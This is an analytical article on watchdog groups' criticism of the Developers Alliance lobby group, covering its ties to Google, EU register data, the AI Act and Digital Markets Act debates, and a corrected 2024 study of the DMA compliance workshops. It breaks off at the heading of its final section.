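# Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's criticism of Developers Alliance

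## Developers Alliance, its critics and the EU laws in dispute

Developers Alliance, formally the Application Developers Alliance, is a US trade association that lobbies governments in the name of people and companies that make software applications. Trade associations are funded by their members or sponsors. Developers Alliance has an office in Brussels, and Google joined it within months of its launch. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that investigate lobbying, have named it in their work on Big Tech, the largest US technology companies, chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Their most direct criticism came in a joint study of October 2024, part of which they later corrected. The dispute is about whether the association speaks for developers or for the large companies among its members, and it has centred on two EU laws, the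 AI Act and the Digital Markets Act.

### Founding, members and money

The association launched on 3 January 2012. Its first president was Jon Potter, a lawyer who had founded the Digital Media Association and run it for about twelve years, according to ADTmag's *AppDev Alliance Launches* (2012). Potter started the group with Jake Ward. Fierce Network's *Jon Potter* reported a year later that the two felt app makers had no collective voice when platform providers and device manufacturers talked among themselves.

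In April 2012 the Application Developers Alliance (2012) announced a founding board of eighteen people. They came from companies including Google, Research In Motion (then the maker of BlackBerry phones), AT&T Interactive, CBS Interactive and the hosting company Rackspace, and from small studios such as TMSOFT and Woobaa Games. *Application Developers Alliance Adds New Members* (Taft, 2012) listed Google as a member the following month. Large companies were therefore openly involved from the start, though Google held one of the eighteen seats.

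Corporate members were to pay annual dues, but individuals could join free by registering on the website. Ward promised ADTmag that developers would nonetheless "drive the bus".

Free sign-up limits what the association's membership figures can show. Its April 2012 release gave two counts of individual developers, more than 4,500 near the top and more than 3,000 in the closing paragraph. By September the Application Developers Alliance (2012) told the US Federal Trade Commission that it had more than 10,000 members, now including publishers and other "stakeholders". After a year Fierce Network put the numbers at around 20,000 developers and about 120 corporate members. In April 2015 the Application Developers Alliance (2015) told the European Commission that it had more than 35,000 members, over 8,000 of them in Europe. Two undated profiles give higher figures. The IT History Society lists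 200 corporate members and a "50,000-strong developer network", and a speaker biography, Lexxion's *Karina Stan*, gives a network of more than 70,000. These figures are, or appear to be, the association's own claims, and a "network" is looser than a membership. They show that many developers once signed up, but not how many pay or have any say in what the association tells lawmakers.

Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) names Developers Alliance among the groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from the company's US public policy team. It gives no amounts, and it lists more than 300 organisations, including universities, chambers of commerce and civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Being listed is good evidence that Google pays a group but poor evidence that Google controls it. The list also includes the Digital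 Media Association, which Potter created earlier, and the Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group that Ward has chaired, according to the council's *Jake Ward*.

Ward left Developers Alliance in 2017 to found a company called Data Protocol and returned in February 2025 as chair of a new board (Hainzinger, 2025, *Developers Alliance announces new board chair*). Two months later, three independent app developers joined the advisory board. One of them, Adri Ofman of the animation app FlipaClip, said that policy debates too often leave small developers out (Hainzinger, 2025, *Developers Alliance announces new advisory board*). Lexxion's undated biography, *Karina Nimară*, lists Nimară as director of EU policy and head of the Brussels office. Nimară previously worked for the Romanian government, including as an attaché at its mission to the EU, and then advised technology firms at the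 consultancy Hanbury Strategy.

### The entry in the EU Transparency Register

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which lobby groups declare their aims, staff, spending and members. It now operates under an agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission that took effect on 1 July 2021. The register's *Guidelines* call it mandatory, while Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call it voluntary. Both descriptions are partly right, because lobbyists must register to get some kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners, but no law compels them to register and nobody can fine them for a false entry.

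Developers Alliance first registered on 26 September 2014, a few months after it began offering services in Europe. The data card in LobbyFacts' *Application Developers Alliance (Developers Alliance)* lists two lobbyists (1.25 full-time equivalent), one European Parliament pass and nine meetings with the Commission, but gives no figure for spending. The head office is a mailbox address in Houston, Texas, with a Washington telephone number.

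The best available date for the staffing and meeting figures is around September 2021, so they may be well off for 2026. According to a banner on the card, LobbyFacts could not keep its figures current after the register changed format on 20 September 2021. The count of nine meetings is also narrow because, according to LobbyFacts, its data until January 2025 covered only meetings with commissioners, their cabinet members and directors-general. A talk with a desk officer who was drafting a law would not appear.

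The missing spending figure on Developers Alliance's LobbyFacts card does not show that the group concealed its spending. LobbyFacts notes that the official register may list a declared sum even where its own card is blank, and refers readers to the group's entry there (number 135037514504-30). The card also carries automatic warnings that make little sense together. Although the spending field is empty, one warning is that the group's costs can hardly be below €10,000, and another is that its declared costs are "extraordinarily high".

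Even an up-to-date entry would call for some caution. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that after the two organisations complained to the register's secretariat about suspect declarations in 2025, registrants changed or withdrew entries worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was additions; the rest had been overstated or was removed when entries were withdrawn. According to the same report, Meta declares more than €10 million a year for EU lobbying, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. An office with 1.25 posts is tiny by comparison, so any influence it has in Brussels must come mostly from the people it is taken to represent.

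### Trade associations and front groups

The association is fairly candid on that point in its register description. It lists "platforms, device manufacturers, carriers" among its members, alongside developers, designers and publishers, and calls itself a "collective voice for developers". By March 2025, Developers Alliance (2025) was describing itself to the US government as the leading advocacy organisation for application developers, "the companies they lead, and the industries that depend on them".

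A front group claims to speak for one group of people while another group funds it and shapes its positions. Corporate funding alone isn't enough, since every trade association would then qualify. ip fray's *Apple/Google/Amazon lobbying front takes astroturfing to new level of deception* (2025) applies much the same test, "funded and controlled", to a different body, ACT | The App Association.

ACT, which also claims to represent app developers, is a useful comparison because the watchdogs have set out a full case against it. In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and LobbyControl filed a complaint about ACT's register entry. They pointed out that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding, that ACT's positions on the Digital Markets Act closely followed Apple's, and that ACT had intervened for Apple in antitrust cases, against what they took to be the interest of developers. If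 they had shown only the funding, ACT could have answered that Apple and small developers happened to want the same things, and the complaint would have been much weaker. Developers Alliance could give the same reply, and nobody has published a figure for Google's share of its budget.

Scholars describe these practices in more neutral terms. *Platform lobbying*, an article on the EU's Digital Services Act, sorts the ways companies influence policy into five strategies: access lobbying, coalition building, stakeholder mobilisation, public relations and funding. A company that pays dues to an association of developers could be using several of these strategies at once without deceiving anyone.

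### The watchdogs

Corporate Europe Observatory dates from 1997, according to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Corporate Europe Observatory*, a profile by one of its funders. It describes itself as a "research and campaign group" and refuses money from companies and EU institutions. Its *Who we are* names its donors and gives the amounts to the euro, which Google's list does not. The 2024 list includes €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, €129,570 from the Open Society Initiative for Europe and €70,167 from Reset, an organisation whose stated goal is to stop Big Tech companies "from profiting off public harm". At least one of its funders therefore has a declared position on the companies it investigates.

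LobbyControl, founded in 2005, does similar work in Germany and at EU level. Its *About Us* puts its 2024 income at €2.06 million, about four fifths from membership fees and individual donations and none from companies or public bodies. The Schöpflin Stiftung, one of its funders, lists LobbyControl's methods as research, background analysis and campaign work.

Their partner in the 2024 study was SOMO, an Amsterdam research organisation that investigates multinational companies. It is the largest of the three, with an income of €6.76 million in 2025, and the only one that reports government grants, which made up €2.55 million of that income. It is also the most outspoken. In its *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Audrey Gaughran, says its mission is to combat corporate power and writes that "we are working to end, or rather, transcend capitalism".

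None of the three is neutral, and none claims to be. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl want a legally binding register with real sanctions, and "firewalls" to keep Big Tech lobbyists away from decisions on digital rights. A finding that an association hides its corporate ties helps that campaign. They also run LobbyFacts, the most convenient source of register data on Developers Alliance. The risk of bias there is small, because LobbyFacts copies official records that anyone can check. It is larger where the watchdogs decide what counts as a "link" to a company or whether somebody failed to disclose one.

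### The AI Act and general-purpose AI

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Chatbots and some other systems mainly have to disclose that they are machines, and most remaining uses face few or no obligations. The duties fall on firms that develop AI systems, called providers, and firms that use them, called deployers.

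General-purpose AI fitted this scheme badly because the Commission's draft tied the duties to a system's intended purpose, and a large language model can do tasks as different as drafting a recipe and ranking job applicants. If a start-up built a recruitment tool on a model from Google, for example, the tool would be high-risk. Under the original draft, the duties to document the training data and test for bias would have fallen mostly on the start-up and its customers, although neither had trained the model or could see inside it.

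Whether a model's maker should have legal duties became one of the hardest-fought questions in the negotiations during 2022 and 2023. Supporters argued that only the maker had the knowledge and means to fix faults that every product built on the model would inherit. Opponents replied that risk comes from the use, that a maker can't foresee thousands of uses, and that strict rules would deter firms from releasing models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and leave the details for later. Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on the makers of the underlying models. That November France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and negotiators settled the matter in December 2023.

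App developers mostly use models made by others. They seem to gain when the model's maker carries the legal duties, but they could lose if the maker raised its prices or kept the model out of Europe.

The final Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and firms further down the chain keep their own duties for high-risk products. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine model makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, before that power took effect, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory argue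 that the package threatens to weaken the Act severely and closely matches what Big Tech had asked for.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest digital platforms. The Commission designates companies that control access to a digital market as gatekeepers, which must then follow a list of rules. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its store. The first gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, with 22 services in total, according to heise online's *Lobbycontrol*. The European Commission (2025) designated Alphabet on 5 September 2023 for eight services, including Google Search, the Android operating system and the Google Play app store, and the obligations applied from 7 March 2024. Many app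 developers sell through Google Play, so they are among the businesses the law is meant to help. Developers Alliance opposes the way the Commission enforces the law. When the Commission announced findings of non-compliance in April 2025, Ward said that they would make developers' work in Europe harder and more expensive, Harris (2025) reported in *Developers Alliance reacts to european DMA investigation*. The Commission also holds public workshops where outsiders can question gatekeepers about their compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO examined attendance at the 2024 workshops in their joint study.

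## What the reports on Big Tech lobbying say about the group

Developers Alliance hardly appears in the watchdogs' work on Big Tech before October 2024. Their large 2021 survey cites it once, for an argument about the Digital Markets Act. The better-known 2023 report on the AI Act covers lobbying through groups that claim to speak for small firms. Its main text does not name Developers Alliance, though a reader could easily take it for one of those groups.

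### An argument about start-ups

In *The Lobby Network*, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) tried to count everyone who lobbied the EU on digital policy and add up their spending. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published the study together in August 2021, when Parliament and the member states were still working on the DMA and its sister law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and online advertising. The researchers found 612 companies, groups and business associations that together spent over €97 million a year, more than any other sector spent on lobbying in Brussels. Ten companies spent almost a third of that total, and Google spent the most, at €5.75 million.

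The researchers found 1,277 companies and groups in the EU Transparency Register that had declared an interest in the digital economy. They kept those whose business depends on digital goods or services and dropped most banks and consultancies, along with publishers and broadcasters. They then added firms the search had missed, using a Forbes list of top digital companies and the membership lists of the main tech trade associations. Registrants declare their spending in bands, and the researchers generally used the bottom of each band, so €97 million is a cautious figure. It also excludes some of the 612 organisations, because 84 companies had no register entry, 18 gave no spending figure, and 69 have a main business that is not digital. The researchers concede that the figures are self-declared.

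These totals cover a whole sector, so they are almost no help in assessing one small association. Developers Alliance isn't in the study's chart of trade associations by spending, which runs from DigitalEurope at €1.25 million down to a German group at €10,000. It is also not among the fifteen organisations that most often met the Commission about the two laws. Of 271 such contacts, 202 were with companies and their associations. Developers Alliance may never have been in the sample, since the register search was for companies.

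Developers Alliance appears on page 24, in a passage on the arguments lobbyists used against the DMA. One argument was that too many rules would keep start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) out of digital markets and so hold back innovation. Bank and colleagues cite Developers Alliance as an example and add that its message echoed the rest of the industry's. Their source is the association's presentation on the DMA, which Max Bank got from the Commission's digital department through an access-to-documents request.

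This is good evidence for the narrow point that Developers Alliance lobbied the Commission on the DMA and that this was one of its arguments. But the study doesn't quote the presentation, so a reader can't tell how strongly the association put the case or which rules it had in mind. The passage also doesn't mention Google's membership or who pays for the group. Nor does the argument itself show that the group is a mouthpiece for Google, since an association whose small members feared the law's side effects would make it too.

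Still, this is a slightly odd argument for small developers to make, because the DMA binds only gatekeepers. It puts no new duties on start-ups and could harm them only indirectly, for example if the platforms' services became worse or more expensive. Some smaller businesses wanted the opposite. Bank and colleagues cite the hotel association HOTREC, which asked for strong rules, and a German association of online retailers, which wanted gatekeepers to make their services work with those of outside sellers. Neither association represents app developers, but their positions show that smaller firms disagreed about the DMA and that nobody could speak for all of them.

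The watchdogs were suspicious of the small-business argument because of a Google strategy paper that leaked in October 2020. In it, Google planned to "reset the political narrative" around the Digital Services Act, partly by stressing what consumers and businesses stood to lose. Bank and colleagues report that the paper mentions the work of one start-up association, Allied for Startups, but they don't report any mention of Developers Alliance.

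### Allied for Startups and SME Connect

The study also profiles Allied for Startups in its passage on SME and start-up associations financed by Big Tech. The only other group profiled there is SME Connect, whose members include Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber. SME Connect describes these companies as "friends of SMEs" and has brought lawmakers and business lobbyists together on panels about both laws.

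The case against Allied for Startups is more detailed. Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Pinterest funded it. It favoured self-regulation and moderate rules, and argued that start-ups need the big platforms to reach consumers. It also ran a joint project on the Digital Services Act with Oxera, an economics consultancy that works for Google. LobbyControl asked both organisations to explain their relationship with Google, and neither answered.

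Bank and colleagues' main objection is that they found no criticism of the large companies in these groups' work, although big platforms buy up young rivals and Apple took 30 per cent of purchases made inside apps. (The newspaper article they cite for the 30 per cent is about Apple halving the fee for smaller developers.) An association's failure to ever complain about its sponsors' prices is a reason for suspicion. The study doesn't check whether Developers Alliance has criticised its own sponsors, though this would be worth doing. It presents the two groups only as "good examples", so its omission of Developers Alliance isn't evidence that the group behaves differently.

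### The letter against rules for general-purpose AI

In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, Schyns (2023) took up the same suspicion in the debate on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory published this report alone, in February 2023. LobbyControl is connected to it through a joint petition for more openness in the final negotiations, which is on the report's summary page (Corporate Europe Observatory, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, 2023).

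Schyns used documents the organisation had obtained through access-to-documents requests, interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and the European Parliament's records of lobby meetings. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies accounted for 39 per cent of the meetings and trade associations for 17 per cent, a combined 56 per cent. Academics, think tanks and civil society accounted for a quarter. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. For 2023 up to November, the corporate share rose to 66 per cent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023).

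These records have large gaps, as Schyns acknowledges. Only the MEPs who steer a law through Parliament for their political groups had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Schyns's inquiries. Assistants, who do much of the drafting, didn't have to report theirs. Even a complete list would show only who attended the meetings, not what they achieved. An entry for Developers Alliance in the underlying data would therefore prove only that the group had met an MEP about AI.

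Much of the lobbying that Schyns describes was open. In April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak argued at a Google-sponsored public event that responsibility for meeting the rules for high-risk systems should fall on firms that adapt a general-purpose model to a risky task, not on the model's makers. Google made the same case to the Commission in writing that July, and Microsoft sent an open letter to the Czech government, which was then chairing the Council. The large business associations BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope lobbied for similar positions in their own names.

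The argument about covert lobbying starts with another letter, from September 2022. In it, BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, led a call for the EU institutions to reject the proposed rules for general-purpose AI. BSA told Schyns that these systems are used mainly for low-risk purposes, and that the rules would burden large and small developers alike and force some out of the market.

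Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, gave Schyns a different account. He said Big Tech had approached some of the small firms in the alliance's network and asked them to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit in the letter for SMEs or start-ups. The reason, according to Schyns, is that smaller firms would have to do the work of complying if the letter succeeded.

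Allied for Startups still signed. Schyns found this surprising for a network of start-up associations and pointed to its sponsors, which by then included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Allied for Startups replied that its sponsors have no voting rights, that it consults its member associations on all its positions, and that many European start-ups would themselves fall under the proposed rules.

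Allied for Startups signed the letter openly, and Bank and colleagues had taken their list of its funders from its own website more than a year earlier. The recruiting of small firms took place out of public view, and for that Schyns relies on Toffaletti, whose organisation was on the other side of the argument. The account is plausible and specific, but Schyns names no firm that received such a request and no company that made one. Google and Meta did not respond to the report, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment.

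Schyns was also too pessimistic about the outcome. The early 2023 report called strict obligations for general-purpose AI highly unlikely, but the final Act put duties on the makers of these models. The signatories of the BSA letter therefore did not get the outright rejection they had asked for.

Schyns does not name Developers Alliance anywhere in the main text, whether as a signatory of the letter, a lobbyist on the AI Act or a front group. The report describes a pattern in which a group with Big Tech sponsors speaks for small firms and takes the sponsors' side. Showing that Developers Alliance fits this pattern would require evidence of what it said about the AI Act and who decided that position, which the report does not provide.

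### The MEPs' complaints

Schyns supports the charge against Allied for Startups and SME Connect by citing a complaint from three social-democratic MEPs, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, about "covert misleading ways" of influencing lawmakers. The complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament* describes what is apparently the same complaint, a letter in which the MEPs asked Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, for the EU to suspend groups that broke the transparency rules.

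In October 2022 the same three complained to the Transparency Register. Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* lists eight targets, which are Google, Meta, Amazon, the trade associations CCIA and IAB Europe, and three groups that claim to represent smaller firms (SME Connect, Allied for Startups and the Connected Commerce Council). Developers Alliance was not among them. Jake Ward has chaired both Developers Alliance and the Connected Commerce Council, but he was not at Developers Alliance in 2022, so the complaint about the council is weak evidence about the association.

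The groups denied wrongdoing in statements reported in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (Lomas, 2022). Allied for Startups said that more than 40 independent start-up associations vote on its mandate every year. That is a better answer than simply being in the register, which was the reply several others gave. A members' vote could at least let start-ups overrule a sponsor, though an annual vote on broad priorities doesn't necessarily settle whether to sign a particular letter. The Connected Commerce Council said the register's staff had already reviewed its entry, found it accurate and closed the case in June 2022. Google pointed out that it declared its partnership with the council.

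SME Connect's defence is less clear. It told Lomas that it would continue "representing views of SME's in the EU policy debates". A few months later Axel Voss, a German MEP whom Schyns had asked about SME Connect's role, said the network represents no particular position and only facilitates discussions. Transparency International EU's *MEP-led lobby organisations* records SME Connect's similar claim that it has no coordinated positions on any legislation, but notes that its events target particular EU policies. A forum can influence lawmakers by choosing the topic and the speakers, even if it never publishes a position.

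Schyns found no public follow-up to the MEPs' first complaint by February 2023. The watchdogs later had some success with their own complaint. According to LobbyControl (2025), Allied for Startups had under-reported its lobby budget for years, and the register made it correct its entry. However, this finding concerns only money and does not show who decides the group's positions.

### Later reports

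The watchdogs' 2025 and 2026 reports deal mainly with the large companies. In April 2025 both organisations accused Big Tech of weakening the code of practice that helps makers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft of the code "regulatory overreach". That October the two organisations updated the 2021 spending figures. The total had risen by 55.6 per cent, from €97 million to €151 million, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The number of registered groups грew only about a fifth, from 612 to 733 (TechCentral.ie, 2025), so most of the growth in spending came from bigger budgets.

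Allied for Startups replied to a 2026 report by Corporate Europe Observatory on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law against addictive and manipulative design. It wrote that start-ups cannot absorb regulatory complexity as larger companies can, and that the new law should not duplicate existing ones. Developers Alliance had made much the same argument about the Digital Markets Act five years earlier.

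LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's June 2026 lobby ranking does not name Developers Alliance, but it covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. The other reports from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to mention the group, though they may do so in passing.

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's short guide for MEPs, *Is Big Tech Lobbying You?*, is more telling because it names specific groups. The guide is undated, but they wrote it for the start of a new parliamentary term, presumably the one that began in July 2024. It warns of four "astroturfing associations", groups that pass off corporate lobbying as the voice of ordinary businesses: SME Connect, Allied for Startups, ACT | The App Association and the European Cloud Alliance, which it links to Microsoft. Developers Alliance is not on the list, although Bank had known of its lobbying since at least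 2021. Bank, with Silva and Vranken, also criticised Developers Alliance directly in *Uncovering Big Tech’s hidden network* in October 2024.

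## The 2024 study of the Digital Markets Act workshops

*Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva and colleagues, says that Alphabet is a member of Developers Alliance and that the association did not disclose its tie to a gatekeeper when it registered for the Commission's DMA workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO published the study on 29 October 2024. The membership claim is well supported. The non-disclosure claim was based on Commission documents that turned out to be incomplete, and it is still unclear whether the claim is true.

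### What the workshops were for

When the DMA's obligations took effect in March 2024, the six gatekeepers had to publish compliance reports. The Commission then held a public workshop on each company. Its schedule listed Apple first, on 18 March, then Alphabet on 21 March and Microsoft last, on 26 March. In its invitation to the Apple workshop, the European Commission (2024) called the views of third parties "crucial" for judging whether a company's changes worked in practice. An app developer could question Apple about its new terms in front of the officials who enforce the law.

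Space in the room was limited, so the Commission allowed each organisation one seat and gave priority to the gatekeeper's representatives, its business users and associations that represent many stakeholders. Journalists, consultants, outside lawyers and academics could join online. An association of app developers therefore had a good claim to a seat, but only because it was supposed to represent those developers.

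Ties to gatekeepers mattered because the Commission asked registrants to state any affiliation, and officials told Silva and colleagues that they used the answers to get a suitable mix of participants. The officials also said that they mostly took the answers at face value for lack of time.

Developers Alliance and Google had both attended four earlier DMA workshops, held between December 2022 and May 2023. The Commission released the attendance lists to Margarida Silva, who co-wrote the study (da Silva 2023, *DMA workshops*). The lists show Developers Alliance under its own name and give no affiliations for anyone.

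### How the researchers counted

In *Attendees DMA compliance workshops* (2024), Vranken asked the Commission on 9 April for the attendees of the March workshops, the organisations they represented and their affiliations to gatekeepers. The Commission sent six files, one per workshop, listing the organisations that had registered. It withheld personal data on privacy grounds. The files did not include the affiliations, so Vranken asked again for any that registrants had indicated on the form. The Commission replied with a seventh file, which it called "the updated list", and did not warn that anything was missing.

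Silva and colleagues turned the list into machine-readable data and used OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, to group different spellings of the same name. They looked up acronyms and foreign names online, and kept the name as entered when they couldn't identify the organisation. When an organisation fitted several categories, they kept the one on the list. Deloitte, for example, could count as a law firm, a lobbying firm or an economic consultancy.

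They then looked for ties to gatekeepers in other sources. For law firms, they used the EU court's database of DMA cases, the Legal 500 directory, LobbyFacts and the firms' websites. For lobbying firms, they used LobbyFacts and the Transparency Register. For trade associations, they used LobbyFacts, the groups' websites and declarations, and the gatekeepers' disclosures to US investors about whom they fund. They did not examine academics or other individuals because they did not have those people's names.

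This method is sensible, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wrote on the registration form. It probably undercounts ties, since it finds only those that are already public.

The workshops drew nearly 4,000 registrations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) said in the press release that 848 of these, or 21 per cent, came from organisations with a known tie to a gatekeeper. These organisations included 34 law firms, 22 lobbying firms, 17 trade associations, 10 economic consultancies and 8 think tanks. The gatekeepers' own employees made up another 5 per cent, bringing the total to 26 per cent. Business users and competitors made up 19 per cent and civil society organisations 1 per cent.

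The share was higher among trade associations. Of their 188 participants, 66 (about 35 per cent) came from associations that Big Tech funds or belongs to. The rest came from associations with no known tie to Big Tech.

The study also counts the people at each workshop who were tied to the company under discussion:

| Registrants from | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Apple | Microsoft | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
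| The company itself | 48 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Law firms | 24 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 13 |
| Lobbying firms | 28 | 24 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Trade associations | 13 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 113 | 73 | 67 | 55 | 53 | 27 |

These figures make "one in five" less striking. The table's entries total 282 people, excluding company employees. It omits think tanks and economic consultancies, which together made up only about 3 per cent of registrations, or roughly 120. The remaining linked registrations, more than 400 of the 848, were apparently for workshops about gatekeepers with which the registrant's organisation had no known tie. A law firm that works for Apple had no obvious reason to help Alphabet, and its lawyers may have signed up only to follow how the Commission was applying a new law.

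More than half of the registrations linked to gatekeepers came from law firms, whose staff the Commission directed to the online session. The figures also count registrations rather than individuals. Ten employees of the law firm Freshfields, for example, signed up for both the Apple and the Meta workshops. The study therefore shows that many people with ties to gatekeepers followed the workshops, but it can't show that they made up a fifth of the participants in the room.

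### Alphabet's membership

Silva and colleagues list Developers Alliance among seven associations that Alphabet belongs to and that together supplied 13 of the 113 Alphabet-linked registrants for the company's workshop. The others include Allied for Startups, DigitalEurope and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). If each association sent at least one person, Developers Alliance sent between one and seven. Even seven would be a small share of the Alphabet-linked registrants, who were mostly the company's own employees, lawyers and hired lobbyists.

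The evidence for the membership itself is good, although the study doesn't identify its source for this association. The group's LobbyFacts description can't have been the only source, because it mentions "platforms" but names no company. Google's list of funded groups (2025) names Developers Alliance, and the researchers relied on disclosures of this kind.

The study's description of the figure goes further than its evidence. According to the study, all 113 people had "a direct contractual relationship" with Alphabet. This is true of employees and outside counsel, but people who work for an association have a contract with the association, and Alphabet is one of its members. A chart of the two sides' resources makes a stronger claim, comparing about 80 Commission officials with 388 people who, according to its text description, work at Big Tech companies. The 388 are the total of the table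 above, which includes 43 people from trade associations, among them whoever Developers Alliance sent to Alphabet's workshop. The chart therefore assumes the disputed point that the association's staff work for Alphabet.

The researchers say that a tie to a company does not always mean agreement with it. They cite European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups that received 1.5 per cent of its annual budget from Apple and still lodged DMA complaints against the company. They argue that such groups should disclose the money anyway. This rule is reasonable and would apply to Developers Alliance whether or not Alphabet shapes its positions.

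### The non-disclosure claim and its correction

As first published, the study said that none of the 66 trade-association participants with ties to Big Tech had disclosed them. Its main example was CCIA, whose members include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Further down, it listed Developers Alliance, Allied for Startups, DigitalEurope, IAB Europe and E-commerce Europe as other associations that had not disclosed their ties. The press release said that one in five attendees had ties to Big Tech "without disclosing it", and heise online reported that only a few participants had complied with the Commission's request.

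CCIA objected that it had declared its ties to all four companies when it registered. On 17 December 2024, seven weeks after publication, it gave the researchers documents to prove this. They found the documents credible and removed the reference to CCIA. They also noted that what the Commission had told them contradicted what it later told CCIA, and said they would ask the Commission to explain.

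The problem affected many participants besides CCIA. A notice at the top of SOMO's version now says that the Commission's release was incomplete and left out most participants' affiliations. Many registrants had disclosed their ties, "contrary to what is stated in the original article". The notice attributes the error to the Commission, mostly with good reason, because Vranken had asked for exactly this information twice.

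Still, the data contained a sign that the Commission's file might be faulty. Almost the only people shown as declaring a tie to a gatekeeper were gatekeepers' own employees and three lawyers. None of the 263 registrations from lobbying firms showed an affiliation, although 22 of those firms had declared gatekeepers as clients in a public register. An entry from the French economy ministry did show one, which the researchers took to be a mistake. Asking a few of the associations what they had written would probably have exposed the error, but the study doesn't mention the researchers doing so.

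SOMO corrected only part of the text. It changed the sentence about trade associations to say that many of these participants disclosed their ties, but the next sentence still calls this "especially surprising", which made sense only when the complaint was that nobody had disclosed any. Elsewhere the page still says that attendees mostly ignored the question and that no lobbying firm disclosed an affiliation. As of June 2026, it still listed Developers Alliance among the associations that did not disclose their ties.

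As of November 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's version still said that none of the trade-association participants had disclosed their ties, still named CCIA, and carried no notice about the Commission's incomplete release. The organisation had corrected the page, but only on when an academic's consultancy was founded. Readers could not tell from the page that the study's main evidence on disclosure had been discredited.

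SOMO maintains in its notice that the study's conclusions still hold. The conclusions about who had ties to gatekeepers and about the companies' greater resources are still accurate, because the researchers established those from other sources. The conclusion in the study's subtitle, that "undisclosed affiliations" distorted the workshops, is hard to accept. If many registrants told the Commission about their ties and it gave some of them seats anyway, the Commission deserves more of the criticism than they do.

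### Did Developers Alliance disclose its tie?

No published evidence settles this. The study links to a full list of registrants with their affiliations, and the Commission's seventh file is attached to Vranken's request, but both come from the incomplete release. An affiliation listed for Developers Alliance in either one would refute the claim, but a blank would prove nothing because CCIA's answer was missing too.

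There appears to be no fuller public release for March 2024. In November 2024, da Silva (2024) asked for the participants and disclosed affiliations from a later workshop on Booking.com in *Booking DMA compliance workshop*, but an answer about that event can't show what Developers Alliance wrote eight months earlier. The European Commission has since become more open about attendance, and its event page for the July 2025 workshop on Alphabet links to the list of participants. The Commission could release the missing answers for the 2024 workshops, or Developers Alliance could produce its registration, as CCIA did.

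SOMO may have kept Developers Alliance on the list because it had checked and found that the association hadn't answered. But SOMO doesn't say so on the page, and the other leftover sentences suggest that nobody fully revised the passage, so the claim should count as unproven.

Even a blank answer would be weak evidence of concealment. Silva and colleagues recommend that the Commission put "more precise questions" on its forms, which suggests that the original question was imprecise. One lawyer declared an affiliation without naming the gatekeeper. An employee of a trade association could have thought the question asked about a personal job or contract with a gatekeeper, and answered no in good faith.

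### What registering shows about influence

The study often calls registrants "attendees" or "participants", but registering for a workshop shows only that an organisation was interested, not that anyone attended or spoke. The researchers describe what representatives of two other groups said at the workshops, ACT | The App Association and the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. ACT's Mike Sax made friendly interventions at the Apple and Amazon workshops without mentioning that both companies fund the group. That criticism still holds after the correction, because it concerns what Sax told the audience, who could not see the registration forms. The study reports nothing similar about Developers Alliance and doesn't say whether it had a seat.

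Speaking up for a gatekeeper doesn't necessarily help it much. After the Apple workshop, Sax wrote on LinkedIn that Apple was clearly committed to meeting the DMA's requirements. Five days later the Commission opened an investigation into whether Apple was imposing undue restrictions on app developers.

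## What Developers Alliance says, and whether its funders decide it

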